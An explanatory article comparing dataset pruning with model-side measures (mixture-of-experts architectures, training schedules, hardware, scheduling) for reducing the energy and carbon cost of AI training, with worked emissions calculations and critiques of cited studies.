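# Cutting the environmental cost of AI without shrinking its datasets: architecture, training algorithms, hardware and scheduling

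## What is the case for saving energy without shrinking the dataset?

Training an AI model uses electricity, and most grids still get some of their power from fossil fuels. Datasets have grown along with models, and researchers who want lower emissions disagree about what to change. Some want developers to train on fewer examples, since large datasets contain a lot of repetition and noise. Others want to keep the data large and varied but use less energy to process it, through better-designed models, faster training procedures, more efficient chips, and schedules that run the work where and when electricity is clean.

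Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) argue for smaller datasets in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They say researchers praise small data without acting on it. They looked at ten published methods for picking a small, representative subset of a dataset. Computational efficiency was a stated motive for eight and energy for three, but only one came with energy measurements. Subset selection is one form of dataset reduction, which covers any method of training on fewer distinct examples, including synthesising a smaller set.

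In their discussion section, Wilson and colleagues also present the opposing case, granting that advances in model architectures, training algorithms, hardware and scheduling can "mitigate some of the environmental impacts" while preserving the benefits of large and diverse data. They add that such changes can be easier to adopt because one team can make them alone. By contrast, a team that trains on three quarters of a standard benchmark cannot directly compare its accuracy with that of teams that used all of it.

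The passage is three sentences long and has no figures or citations. It combines an engineering claim, that these model-side changes save a worthwhile amount of energy, with a claim about how research groups behave. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right.

Wilson and colleagues also concede that bigger datasets generally make models more robust when conditions change, and that they cover rare events that matter for safety, for example in autonomous driving. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) do not take part in this debate. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German Informatics Society, they treat algorithmic efficiency as insufficient by itself and call for mandatory life-cycle assessments before companies release or deploy models at scale.

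### How training uses electricity

ImageNet-1K, a standard computer vision dataset, holds 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A neural network that learns to sort them starts with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of photographs, say 256, through the network and measures how wrong the predictions are. It then calculates the gradient, which is how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. The optimiser, a rule such as the widely used AdamW, uses the gradient to update the weights. At 256 photographs per step, one full pass through the dataset, called an epoch, takes 5,000 steps.

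Training usually takes many epochs. A 300-epoch run on ImageNet-1K processes 384 million samples, although the dataset contains only 1.28 million images. Electricity use rises with the number of samples processed. A training algorithm that reached the same accuracy in 150 epochs would halve that number without discarding any images.

Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple operations in parallel. The central processor (CPU), which loads and prepares the images, also uses power, as do memory, network links and fans. When Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, trained networks on medical images, the GPU accounted for only 50–60% of the energy they recorded, and the CPU and memory used the rest. Machines also draw power when idle. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power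 Models*, studied a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs that drew 1.8 kW when idle and averaged 7.8 kW in its most demanding training run.

Besides powering its servers, a data center needs electricity for cooling and power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, the facility uses an extra half kilowatt-hour for every kilowatt-hour of computing. Google, in *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, puts its own overhead at 10%, or a PUE of about 1.1. The global average for 2018 was 1.58, according to the survey figure Anthony and colleagues built into their software.

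### The accounting formula

These quantities combine into one expression for the carbon emissions of a training run:

$$
\text{emissions} = \underbrace{N \times e \times \text{PUE} \times I}_{\text{operational}} + \underbrace{\frac{t}{T} \times M}_{\text{embodied}}
$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples processed, counting repeats, and $e$ is the energy used per sample. The carbon intensity $I$ is the grams of CO2 equivalent that the grid emits per kilowatt-hour, a measure that counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. Together these terms give the operational emissions, which come from the electricity the hardware uses while running.

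Embodied emissions come from mining, manufacturing, transporting and disposing of the hardware. The formula assigns the run a fraction $t/T$ of the machine's embodied total $M$, where $t$ is the time the run occupies the machine and $T$ is the machine's working lifetime. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) applied this rule to models at Meta and found a split of roughly 30% embodied to 70% operational. The split varies widely. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) modelled a single server in Germany over six years and found that embodied emissions made up about half of the total when the server was lightly used and about a quarter when it was busy. Water and metals need separate accounts because their totals do not follow the carbon total.

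Each measure in the dispute acts on a different part of the formula.

| Measure | What it lowers | What it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset reduction | $N$, if the number of epochs stays the same | Energy spent choosing which examples to keep |
| Better training algorithm | $N$, through fewer epochs | $e$, if each step does more arithmetic |
| Different architecture | $e$, through fewer operations per example | $N$, if the network learns more slowly |
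| Software settings and power caps | $e$ | $t$, if the run takes longer |
| Newer hardware | $e$ | $M$ |
| Scheduling | $I$, and PUE if the job moves to a better building | Time that machines spend waiting |

Because the operational terms multiply, a 25% cut in any one of them lowers operational emissions by 25%, so carbon alone gives no reason to prefer cutting the dataset. This is the simplest argument for the model-side route, but it holds only if the other factors don't change. López-Rauhut and colleagues caution that their efficiency figures measure images processed per joule, which is $1/e$, and that some of the settings they tested may change how long a model needs to converge. A setting that halves $e$ but doubles $N$ saves nothing. The same caution applies to pruning. When Wilson and colleagues removed a quarter of ImageNet-1K, energy per epoch fell by 24% to 33%, depending on the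 network.

The formula covers training. Once a model is in service, its footprint depends on the number of requests and the energy per request. Training on fewer photographs leaves the finished network the same size, so each answer uses as much energy as before, whereas a leaner architecture can reduce the energy used both in training and for each answer. Wu and colleagues put Meta's AI power capacity at roughly 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference (answering requests with a trained model). Those proportions are some years old and come from one company, but wherever inference takes that large a share, a measure confined to training can reduce only the smaller part of the footprint.

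### One training run, worked through

Wilson and colleagues supply a convenient reference case. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, on ImageNet-1K with a single NVIDIA A100 GPU, and recorded an average of 0.394 kWh per epoch. That comes to about 1.1 joules per photograph. Taking 300 epochs as a representative schedule gives:

$$
0.394 \text{ kWh} \times 300 \approx 118 \text{ kWh}, \qquad 118 \text{ kWh} \times 445 \text{ g/kWh} \approx 53 \text{ kg CO}_2\text{e}
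$$

The 445 g/kWh figure is a global average from the International Energy Agency. The same run would emit about 2.5 kg on Lesotho's grid (21 g/kWh), which Wilson and colleagues use as their low-carbon comparison, and about 155 kg on Turkmenistan's (1,310 g/kWh).

Wilson and colleagues estimated the total by running ten epochs three times and scaling the average up to 300 epochs. They counted only the electricity used by the CPU and GPU, leaving out disks, fans, network equipment, embodied emissions and any earlier trial runs. Keeping a copy of the dataset on disk adds little. At their figure of 60 kWh per terabyte per year, the 130 GB of ImageNet-1K needs about 8 kWh a year.

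The 0.394 kWh probably already includes building overhead, though Wilson and colleagues do not state this. They measured energy with Carbontracker, software by Anthony and colleagues that multiplies the energy it records by an overhead factor (PUE) before reporting a result. Multiplying by PUE again therefore risks counting the overhead twice. The factor has changed between versions of the software. One set of release notes, reproduced by the software-security company Safety, gives 1.55. At that value the chips themselves would have used only about 76 of the 118 kWh.

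The run's share of the machine's embodied emissions can also be roughly estimated. At 40.7 minutes per epoch, the run occupies the machine for about eight and a half days. López-Rauhut and colleagues' figures imply some 1,300 kg of embodied emissions for a server with one older GPU, over an eight-year life. If a comparable machine worked around the clock, the run's share would be about 4 kg. If it stood idle 70% of the time, the same emissions would be divided among fewer working hours, and the share would rise to about 13 kg. That is modest next to the 53 kg of operational emissions, but it would exceed the run's operational emissions on Lesotho's grid.

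One run of this size uses little energy, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers carried out about 46,000 such runs between 2017 and 2025, using 5.46 GWh and emitting roughly 2,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. They call this a strict lower bound because it omits unpublished work. But the total also assumes that every run used the same network and 300 epochs. Smaller networks or shorter schedules would lower it, so it is safer to treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

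### Measuring the energy

Researchers obtain figures like 0.394 kWh in three ways. The crudest is to multiply running time by the chip or server's rated power, the maximum its manufacturer specifies (often called thermal design power). Software trackers such as Carbontracker and CodeCarbon read the power sensors inside the chips every few seconds and add up the results. A wattmeter between the machine and the wall socket measures all the power the computer draws, but can rarely be installed on rented machines.

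Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared rated-power estimates, CodeCarbon and a plug-in meter on one workstation, using a camera to record the meter's display. Across 50 image and language models, the rated-power estimates and CodeCarbon both differed from the meter reading by up to 40%. CodeCarbon's figures were always too low because it doesn't measure the power supply or the cooling. The rated-power estimates were too high for small models and too low for large ones. Fischer tested only inference, so the exact percentages may not carry over to training, but the methods have the same limitations there.

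Rated power can also overstate actual use. Newkirk and colleagues found that their H100 servers never averaged more than 76% of the rated 10.2 kW during training, and that estimates from the rating were off by 27–37%. The two results are compatible because a chip's rating leaves out the rest of the computer, while a whole server's rating assumes that every part runs at full power at once.

Sensor readings can also be inaccurate, because on some GPUs the sensor averages power over only a quarter of each update period. In tests on nine workloads, *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found an average error of 39% when a job was run once and the reported numbers were taken as correct. Errors reached 70% and varied at random between workloads. A more careful procedure reduced the average to about 5%. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) reports that when CodeCarbon finds no sensors,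 it assumes the hardware runs at half its rated power.

With errors of this size, 118 kWh is useful for comparisons but a poor absolute figure. Percentage savings are more reliable, provided the same tool took both readings on the same machine, because a tracker that misses a fifth of the electricity both before and after a change still gives the right ratio. The ratio is wrong, however, if the change affects the measured and unmeasured parts differently. Suppose a GPU draws 300 W and the rest of the computer 200 W, and a power cap brings the GPU down to 240 W while making the run 10% longer. A GPU-only reading would show a saving of 12%. A wattmeter would show about 3%, because the rest of the machine has to stay on for the extra time.

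## When does a smaller dataset save energy, and what can it lose?

Electricity use depends on the number of samples processed, so pruning a dataset (removing examples from it) saves energy only if that number falls too. Whether it falls depends on what the team holds constant when the dataset shrinks.

A team that deletes a quarter of ImageNet-1K keeps 960,000 photographs. If it still trains for 300 epochs, it processes 288 million samples instead of 384 million, and energy use should fall by about a quarter. If it keeps the original 1.5 million training steps, it goes through the smaller dataset 400 times and saves nothing, because it still processes 384 million samples. Okanovic, Waleffe and colleagues (2023) note in *Repeated Random Sampling for Minimizing the Time-to-Accuracy of Learning* that training on half the data for 200 epochs takes as much computation as training on all of it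 for 100, and that pruning research generally assumes a fixed number of epochs.

Developers of large language models often decide how many tokens (words or pieces of words) to process, then find enough text to reach that number. If they delete duplicate web pages, they replace them with other text or repeat what remains. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which models trained on repeated text performed nearly as well as models with an unlimited supply of new text. They take this as a sign that using less data is viable even for the largest models. But repeating text doesn't save electricity if the total number of tokens processed stays the same.

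When the number of training passes over the data stays fixed, using less data takes less energy. Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Green AI*, trained small classical models to spot spam in 5,574 text messages and cut the number of messages in steps of 10%. Energy use fell by up to 92% for a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), with some loss of accuracy. Switching algorithms while keeping all the messages changed energy use by up to a factor of 100. These were tiny workloads on an ordinary computer, so the percentages don't carry over to large neural networks.

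### Accuracy after pruning

Some well-known pruning papers hold the number of training steps constant. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on ImageNet subsets of several sizes, always for 300,000 steps of 256 images. That is about 60 passes through the full dataset, or about 600 through a subset with 90% of the images removed. Giving every network the same number of weight updates is a good way to compare the quality of subsets, but training on the smaller ones took about as much energy as training on the full dataset.

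This matters for one of the two methods Wilson and colleagues base their case on. *Data Pruning by Information Maximization* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced InfoMax, which favours images that are individually informative and not too similar to one another. With 30% of ImageNet-1K removed, a ResNet-34 reached 73.3% accuracy, against 73.1% with all the data. But Tan and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on the subset as on the full dataset, so the network saw each remaining image about 1.4 times as often. Their result is evidence that the deleted images were largely redundant, but not that deleting them saves energy.

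The other method is Dyn-Unc, short for dynamic uncertainty, from He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*. They trained Swin-T, an image classifier with 28 million weights, for 300 epochs, so their pruned runs did process fewer samples. Accuracy was 79.58% on the full dataset and 79.54% with a quarter removed, and that difference is well within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell to 79.14% with 30% removed and 77.64% with 50% removed. Removing a quarter at random lowered it to 77.82%.

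Wilson and colleagues write that pruning with InfoMax can remove up to 35% of ImageNet-1K without loss, but their chart caption puts the limit for the two methods at 25–30%. The original papers support the caption. Tan and colleagues tested removing 30% and 50% of the data but nothing in between, and accuracy at 50% was 72.8%.

### The measured saving

The 24–33% saving per epoch comes from three networks that Wilson and colleagues trained both on all of ImageNet-1K and on a random three quarters of it. The last column shows their energy figures divided by the number of images.

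| Network | kWh per epoch, all images | kWh per epoch, 75% of images | Energy saved | Time saved | Change in energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.280 | 0.199 | 29% | 32% | −5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.394 | 0.265 | 33% | 40% | −10% |
| Swin-T | 0.700 | 0.530 | 24% | 24% | +1% |

Using a quarter fewer samples should save about a quarter of the energy, and for Swin-T it did. Energy use fell by more than a quarter for the two ResNets, so something besides the number of samples must have changed. Wilson and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they use the mismatch to argue that researchers should measure time and energy separately.

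ResNet-50 processed about 525 images per second on the full dataset and about 660 on the smaller one, where the machine drew about 12% more power. This would be expected if the GPU had been waiting for images in the full run. A smaller dataset may fit more easily into the computer's memory, which would cut the time spent reading from disk. Swin-T does more arithmetic per image, so the GPU would be less likely to wait, and its speed hardly changed between the two datasets. Other jobs on a shared machine could also have slowed the full runs.

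If slow loading caused the extra saving, a faster loading system would achieve the same saving without removing any images, so the saving due to pruning would be closer to 25% than to 33%.

### The ImageNet total

Wilson and colleagues based their total of 5.46 GWh on an estimated 46,179 training runs. To count the runs, they used a language model to identify which papers accepted between 2017 and 2022 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, trained a network on ImageNet from scratch. They extended the trend to 2025 with a straight-line fit, then applied the ICLR share for each year to the number of publications, in any venue, that mentioned ImageNet. They checked 40 of the model's labels by hand, found one error, and used the resulting 2.5% as the uncertainty of the energy total.

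The appendix calculation has two problems, both much larger than 2.5%. It applies the yearly shares in reverse order, so 2017 publications get the 2025 share (8.5%) and 2025 publications get the 2017 share (14.3%). The correct order gives about 41,000 runs and 4.8 GWh.

The second problem is that the paper defines the share inconsistently. The main text describes it as the fraction of ImageNet-mentioning papers that trained from scratch, but the appendix divides by all accepted ICLR papers. The main text's definition gives about 115,000 runs and 13.6 GWh.

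The true figure is still uncertain after either correction. Many publications that mention ImageNet come from applied fields, where researchers often download a trained network instead of training one, so ICLR's share is probably too high for them. But the method counts only one run per paper, which is too low when researchers train many networks to compare designs.

Wilson and colleagues calculate that a version of ImageNet with a quarter fewer images, shared from the start, would have saved 1.4–1.9 GWh. That estimate is subject to all of these uncertainties, and it assumes that every user would have trained for the same number of epochs.

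### The cost of choosing what to keep

Random deletion is free, but careful selection usually isn't. To find the images Dyn-Unc keeps, He and colleagues first train a network on the whole dataset. After each epoch $k$ they record $p_k(x)$, the probability that the network gives to the correct label of image $x$. They take the standard deviation of these values over a window of ten epochs, slide the window through the run, and average:

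$$
U(x) = \frac{1}{K-J}\sum_{k} \text{std}\big(p_k(x), \dots, p_{k+J-1}(x)\big), \qquad J = 10
$$

Here $K$ is the number of epochs. Images that the network always classifies correctly have a low $U$, and so do images it never learns, many of which have wrong labels. He et al. delete the images with the lowest $U$. One deleted image was a photograph of a cowboy boot labelled "buckle".

The selection therefore costs a full training run, which has to be recovered from later ones. The number of later runs needed to break even is

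$$
K^* = \frac{\text{energy used for selection}}{\text{energy of a full run} - \text{energy of a pruned run}}
$$

*Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses this formula for time, and it works equally well for energy. If selection uses as much energy as one full run and pruning saves 24–33%, $K^*$ is between 3.0 and 4.2, which matches the "three to four" runs that Wilson and colleagues give. By their Swin-T figures, a 300-epoch run uses 210 kWh on the full dataset and 159 kWh on the pruned one. A team that selects and then trains once uses 369 kWh, and the second run is unnecessary because the selection run already produced a network trained on all the data.

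Other methods spend less on selection, but the accounting isn't always complete:

- InfoMax took 16 minutes to select from about a million images, by Tan and colleagues' timing. In its more accurate form, however, it also needs a network trained on the dataset to supply the scores, and they call that expense non-negligible. Its cheaper form uses a network that others have already trained.
- *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model's help and picks an ImageNet subset in about 30 minutes on two A100 GPUs. That is 15 times faster than methods that track a full training run, and the subset serves several architectures.
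- For an earlier method, D² Pruning, *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) counts the arithmetic in an ImageNet example. Training the network that scores the images takes 623 quadrillion operations, while training the final network on the chosen subset takes 280 quadrillion.

Selection also takes a nearly fixed amount of time, because most methods must scan the whole dataset before they can discard anything. Liu and Han timed Herding, which picks images whose average resembles the average of their category. On four datasets, at least 95% of its selection time did not depend on how many images it kept. A smaller subset therefore shortens training but barely shortens selection, so at 5% of ImageNet, selection took 62–77% of the total time for the methods they timed.

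Reusing a pruned dataset can spread the energy used to select it over many training runs, provided that a subset chosen with one architecture also works for others. This seems to hold at moderate pruning. He et al. used Swin-T to select 75% of ImageNet, then trained two other networks on that subset. Compared with training on the full dataset, accuracy fell by 0.13 points for ConvNeXt-T and 0.4 points for ResNet-50. These results make sharing one pruned dataset more plausible than having each team select its own.

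### Pruning against simply training for less time

A team with a limited energy budget can instead keep every image and train for fewer epochs. Liu and Han compared this approach with training on a subset, counting the time needed to select the data. They trained ResNet-18, a small classifier, on ImageNet with a budget of about 18 GPU-hours. Training on all the images for fewer epochs reached 66.17% accuracy, compared with 65.83% for a random subset and 64.12% for a subset chosen by Herding, which took 5.45 hours to select before training began.

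They repeated the exercise at sixteen budget levels on two smaller datasets, letting each method use its best combination of subset size and epochs. The winner was always a random subset, all the data for fewer epochs, or a fresh random sample in each epoch, never a method that scored or compared images. Leaving selection out of Herding's budget did not change any of the winners.

Liu and Han measured time, not energy, on one type of GPU, and they did not test InfoMax or Dyn-Unc. The older methods they tested may be weaker than current ones. But Liu and Han corrected nine errors in DeepCore, a software library used for many pruning comparisons. One error made Herding pick the farthest image instead of the nearest, and fixing it added 5.9 points of accuracy in one test.

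This result weakens the energy case for one-off pruning more than any other evidence here. If shortening the run gives better accuracy for the same energy, a team gains nothing by deleting data. The case for selecting a subset is then strongest when many teams reuse it or when selecting it takes almost no energy.

### What the deleted examples contribute

Moderate pruning has reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet's standard test. Heavy pruning has reduced it a great deal, and the reason is relevant to the claim that large, diverse datasets are worth keeping.

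Many methods delete the easiest examples first. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) scores the images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small photographs. The images scored as easiest are plain views of typical objects, while the hardest are blurry, taken from odd angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. Deleting some of the typical images does little harm because plenty remain, but deleting 90% of the dataset in this order can remove nearly all of them.

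Zheng and colleagues tested a method that keeps the images a network repeatedly forgets during training. With 30% of CIFAR-10 deleted, accuracy was 95.36%. With 90% deleted, it was 34.03%, compared with 79.04% when training on a random tenth of the dataset.

To explain the collapse, Zheng and colleagues calculated the average distance from a test image to the nearest remaining training image, using a trained network's internal features to define distance. At 30% pruning, the distance was almost the same for the forgetting method (0.492) and random deletion (0.496). At 90%, it was 0.631 for the forgetting method and 0.589 for random deletion, so the images the method kept covered the range of possible inputs less well than a random sample. They then deleted the hardest images and sampled the rest from every level of difficulty. This raised accuracy at 90% pruning to 85.7%, still about ten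 points below training on the full dataset.

Any rule for deleting data puts rare examples at risk. Suppose ImageNet contains eight photographs of some unusual kind of bridge. Deleting a random 25% of the dataset would remove all eight about once in 65,000 attempts, and deleting 90% would do so 43% of the time. Even a mild cut can remove something that appears only once, and the average over the test set would barely change.

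There is little evidence on how networks trained on smaller datasets perform when conditions change. He et al. tested whether networks could tell when an image came from a category absent from ImageNet-1K. A perfect score is 100, and guessing scores about 17. The network trained on all the data scored 21.98, and the one trained on 75% scored 22.51. This result is reassuring but weak evidence, because both scores are poor and the test does not measure accuracy on familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

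The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. Liu and Han trained on 83,000 medical scans of the retina in four categories, where a random 5% of the images came within one point of full-data accuracy, but accuracy fell to 27.65% with a method that kept the hardest scans. A dataset with few examples per category can spare few images. On CUB-200, which has about 6,000 photographs of 200 bird species, most methods could not reach 90% of full-data accuracy even with 70% of the images.

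Nearly all of these tests concern classification. A network that sorts images can ignore much of their detail, but one that generates images has to reproduce fine structure and unusual cases. Wilson and colleagues caution that a subset good enough for classification may be inadequate for training an image generator. They raise a similar concern about robotics, where each demonstration can be expensive to record, although they point to recent work that pruned robot data successfully.

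### Can removing data improve it?

Defenders of smaller datasets reply that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse. It can hold millions of similar examples from one group and a handful from another, and a network may learn to rely on the imbalance.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits. In the most biased version, 99% of the images of each digit shared a colour, so a classifier could score well by learning colours instead of shapes. Sampling the majority and minority groups equally removed the misleading pattern, and helped more when the bias was stronger.

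The experiment's gain came from changing the proportions of the groups, not from using less data, and the team had to know which group each image belonged to. Where the minority group was too small, they made altered copies of its images to fill the quota. A team could also keep every image and give minority examples more weight during training, which Wilson and colleagues tested alongside balanced sampling. Random pruning leaves the proportions about the same but makes the minority group smaller, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive pruning may amplify bias.

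The argument that large datasets contain a lot of repetition is stronger, especially for text. Liu and Han note that developers of frontier language models already train on curated fractions of the web. For fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to new tasks, a very small fraction of the data can be enough. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with seven billion weights on 5% of about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers. It scored 47.2 on difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 41.7 when the same number of examples was chosen with an earlier method, D² Pruning.

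Fine-tuning runs usually have a fixed number of epochs, so training on a twentieth of the examples would use roughly a twentieth of the energy. But the scores that Tan and colleagues used require a preliminary fine-tuning run on the whole collection, so the saving starts with the second run. In pretraining, better text can produce a better model for the same electricity, but emissions fall only if the developer also processes fewer tokens.

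## How much energy can a different model architecture save?

Deleting examples lowers the number of samples a model processes. Changing the architecture, meaning what a network's layers compute and how they connect, mostly changes the energy each sample takes. For language models, researchers estimate the effect with a short formula:

$$
C \approx 6 \times W \times N
$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and $N$ is still the number of samples processed, here counted in tokens. $W$ is the number of active weights, the ones the computer uses for any one token. For each active weight, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more operations. A finished model only makes predictions, so it needs about a third as much arithmetic per token as training does.

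Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, turned the formula into electricity for an Arabic language model with 13 billion weights and 150 billion tokens of text. That comes to $1.17 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Their A100 GPUs each managed about $10^{14}$ useful operations per second, so the run needs some 32,500 GPU-hours. Each GPU, with its share of the server's two CPUs, has a rated power of 470 W, and the building's PUE is 1.5:

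$$
32{,}500 \text{ h} \times 0.47 \text{ kW} \times 1.5 \approx 22.9 \text{ MWh}
$$

An architecture that halves $W$ for the same number of tokens halves the number of operations. It halves the electricity only if the chips use the same energy per operation, and often they don't.

### Using only some of the weights

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention block, where a token takes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A dense model uses all its weights to process every token.

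A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The other experts do no computation for that token, but they still learn from the tokens they receive.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes two models of this kind. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 256 experts in each layer and sends each token to six of them, plus one expert that every token uses. Only 13 billion of its 284 billion weights are active for any one token. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A dense model with 1.6 trillion weights would need 33 times as many for the same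 text, but that ratio exaggerates the saving, because a much smaller dense model might match V4-Pro's quality.

Routing also causes problems in training. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little, so DeepSeek adjusts the routing scores to even out the load. DeepSeek also saw sudden jumps in the training error, always tied to outlying values in the expert layers. Going back to an earlier saved state fixed the problem only temporarily, and repeating the training from that point uses more electricity.

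### Equal data and equal quality

A fair test trains both architectures on the same data until they perform equally well, then compares the energy used. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained a dense model with 6.1 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion, 0.85 billion of them active, on the same trillion tokens. The models' final training losses (the error that training tries to reduce) differed by about 0.01. Across the benchmarks, the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0.

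This result, achieved with a seventh of the operations, strongly supports the claim that architecture can save compute while the data stay the same. But the two models' scores differed widely on some of the benchmarks in the average. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the mixture-of-experts model scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. The dense model also learned faster early in training, so a short run would have favoured it. Tian and colleagues, who trained over 300 models, found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with the training budget.

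*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula to more than 280 training runs to find the best model design for a given compute budget. At $10^{22}$ operations, the best dense model has 18.8 billion weights and trains on 89 billion tokens. The best mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active weights and trains on 137 billion tokens. The more efficient architecture therefore works best with about 55% more text, which suits teams that want to keep their datasets large. A team with a fixed dataset would have to repeat some of its text or accept a smaller gain.

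A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues held the dataset fixed and concluded that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient only up to a certain size. Tian and colleagues argue that the fixed dataset left those models undertrained. That is a fair objection when choosing an architecture for plentiful text, but a team that cannot get more text needs the fixed-data comparison. Tian and colleagues' trillion-token test shows that the saving from mixture-of-experts models can persist on a fixed dataset if it is large enough.

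Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, made the test stricter by equalising the total number of weights as well as data and compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion weights and over 50 with about 7 billion, and found that mixture-of-experts models can still outperform dense ones if the share of active weights is in the right range. This improves quality for the same compute, so a team would save energy only by stopping training once the model matched the dense one.

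### What the meters recorded

All of these comparisons count operations, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has published energy figures for both kinds of model. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged GPU power several times a second on one server in each run and multiplied it by the number of servers. The last column divides their energy figures by the number of tokens processed.

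| Model | Active weights | Tokens processed | Energy | Energy per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B (dense) | about 1 billion | 3 trillion | 30 MWh | 10.0 MWh |
| OLMoE (mixture of experts) | 1.3 billion of 6.9 billion | 5 trillion | 54 MWh | 10.8 MWh |
| OLMo 2 7B (dense) | about 7 billion | 4 trillion | 157 MWh | 39.3 MWh |

Per token, OLMoE used 8% more energy than a dense model with about as many active weights, but 72% less than one with about as many total weights. Morrison and colleagues attribute the extra 8% mostly to routing, though OLMoE also had slightly more active weights, which could explain it too.

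The 72% saving is per token and does not account for differences in model quality. The three models differ in their training data and in how long they trained, and Morrison and colleagues compared only their energy use, not their abilities. The figures also leave out CPUs, memory and fans. The same accounts include a dense model with 13 billion weights, but its row is unreliable. It lists 230 MWh, while its carbon and water figures both imply about 288 MWh. Applying the building's overhead factor of 1.12 twice would produce this gap.

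OLMoE's 72% energy saving is smaller than its active weights alone would predict. It has about 19% as many active weights as OLMo 2 7B but used 27% as much energy per token. It used about 5 joules per trillion operations, compared with about 3.4 for OLMo 2 7B. If DeepSeek's chips used between 3.4 and 5 joules per trillion operations, training V4-Pro would have taken roughly 9 to 13 GWh. This is a crude extrapolation to different hardware and a much larger model. Even so, one such run would probably have used more electricity than the 5 GWh or so that Wilson and colleagues estimate for all published ImageNet training from 2017 to 2025, and small percentage savings matter more at that scale.

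Experiments before the final run also use energy. Ai2's 35 development runs for its mixture-of-experts model used 19 MWh, about a third as much as the final run. The ratio was similar for its dense models with 7 billion weights, so in this case developing the newer architecture did not use proportionally more energy.

### Why counting operations misleads

GPUs are fastest when they apply one large block of weights to many tokens at once, but a mixture-of-experts layer sends tokens to different experts, so each expert receives a small batch. When the experts are on different chips, tokens also have to move between them.

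Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured the extra GPU time in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. They varied the number of experts but kept the number of active weights and training tokens the same, so the formula predicts the same compute for every model. Models with 4, 16 and 32 experts took 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as the dense model. The chips reached 35.7% of their theoretical speed on the dense models and 22.0% on those with 32 experts. At that rate, a sevenfold saving in operations would become a fourfold saving in GPU-hours. Energy use probably rises less than GPU time, since chips draw less power while waiting than while working, but Dag and colleagues did not report energy.

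They attribute the slowdown to their own code, which they had not tuned for each design, and say that better tuning could recover much of the lost speed. DeepSeek's results support this. Its engineers split the experts into groups so that the chips can compute on one group while tokens for the next are still arriving. This made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong implementations without the overlap. The slowdown therefore depends on how much engineering a team can do, and a small group using a mixture-of-experts design with ordinary software should expect to save less than the formula predicts.

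The same problem appears when a trained model is in use. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, found that OLMoE used up to 54% more energy than the dense OLMo 1B, although it used far less than the dense 7B model. The cause was the program that runs the expert layers, which was 20% slower than the dense equivalent with one request at a time and 63% slower with eight. Routing added almost no delay.

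The energy an architecture saves also depends on traffic. Morrison and colleagues sent 2,400 chat prompts to models on a single GPU. When all the prompts arrived at once, OLMoE used 0.006 kWh and OLMo 1B used 0.004 kWh. At one prompt per second, OLMoE used less than OLMo 1B, at 0.151 kWh compared with 0.165 kWh. OLMo 2 7B used the most in both cases, at 0.018 and 0.358 kWh. A lightly used chip spends most of its time waiting, so the architecture makes less difference to the total.

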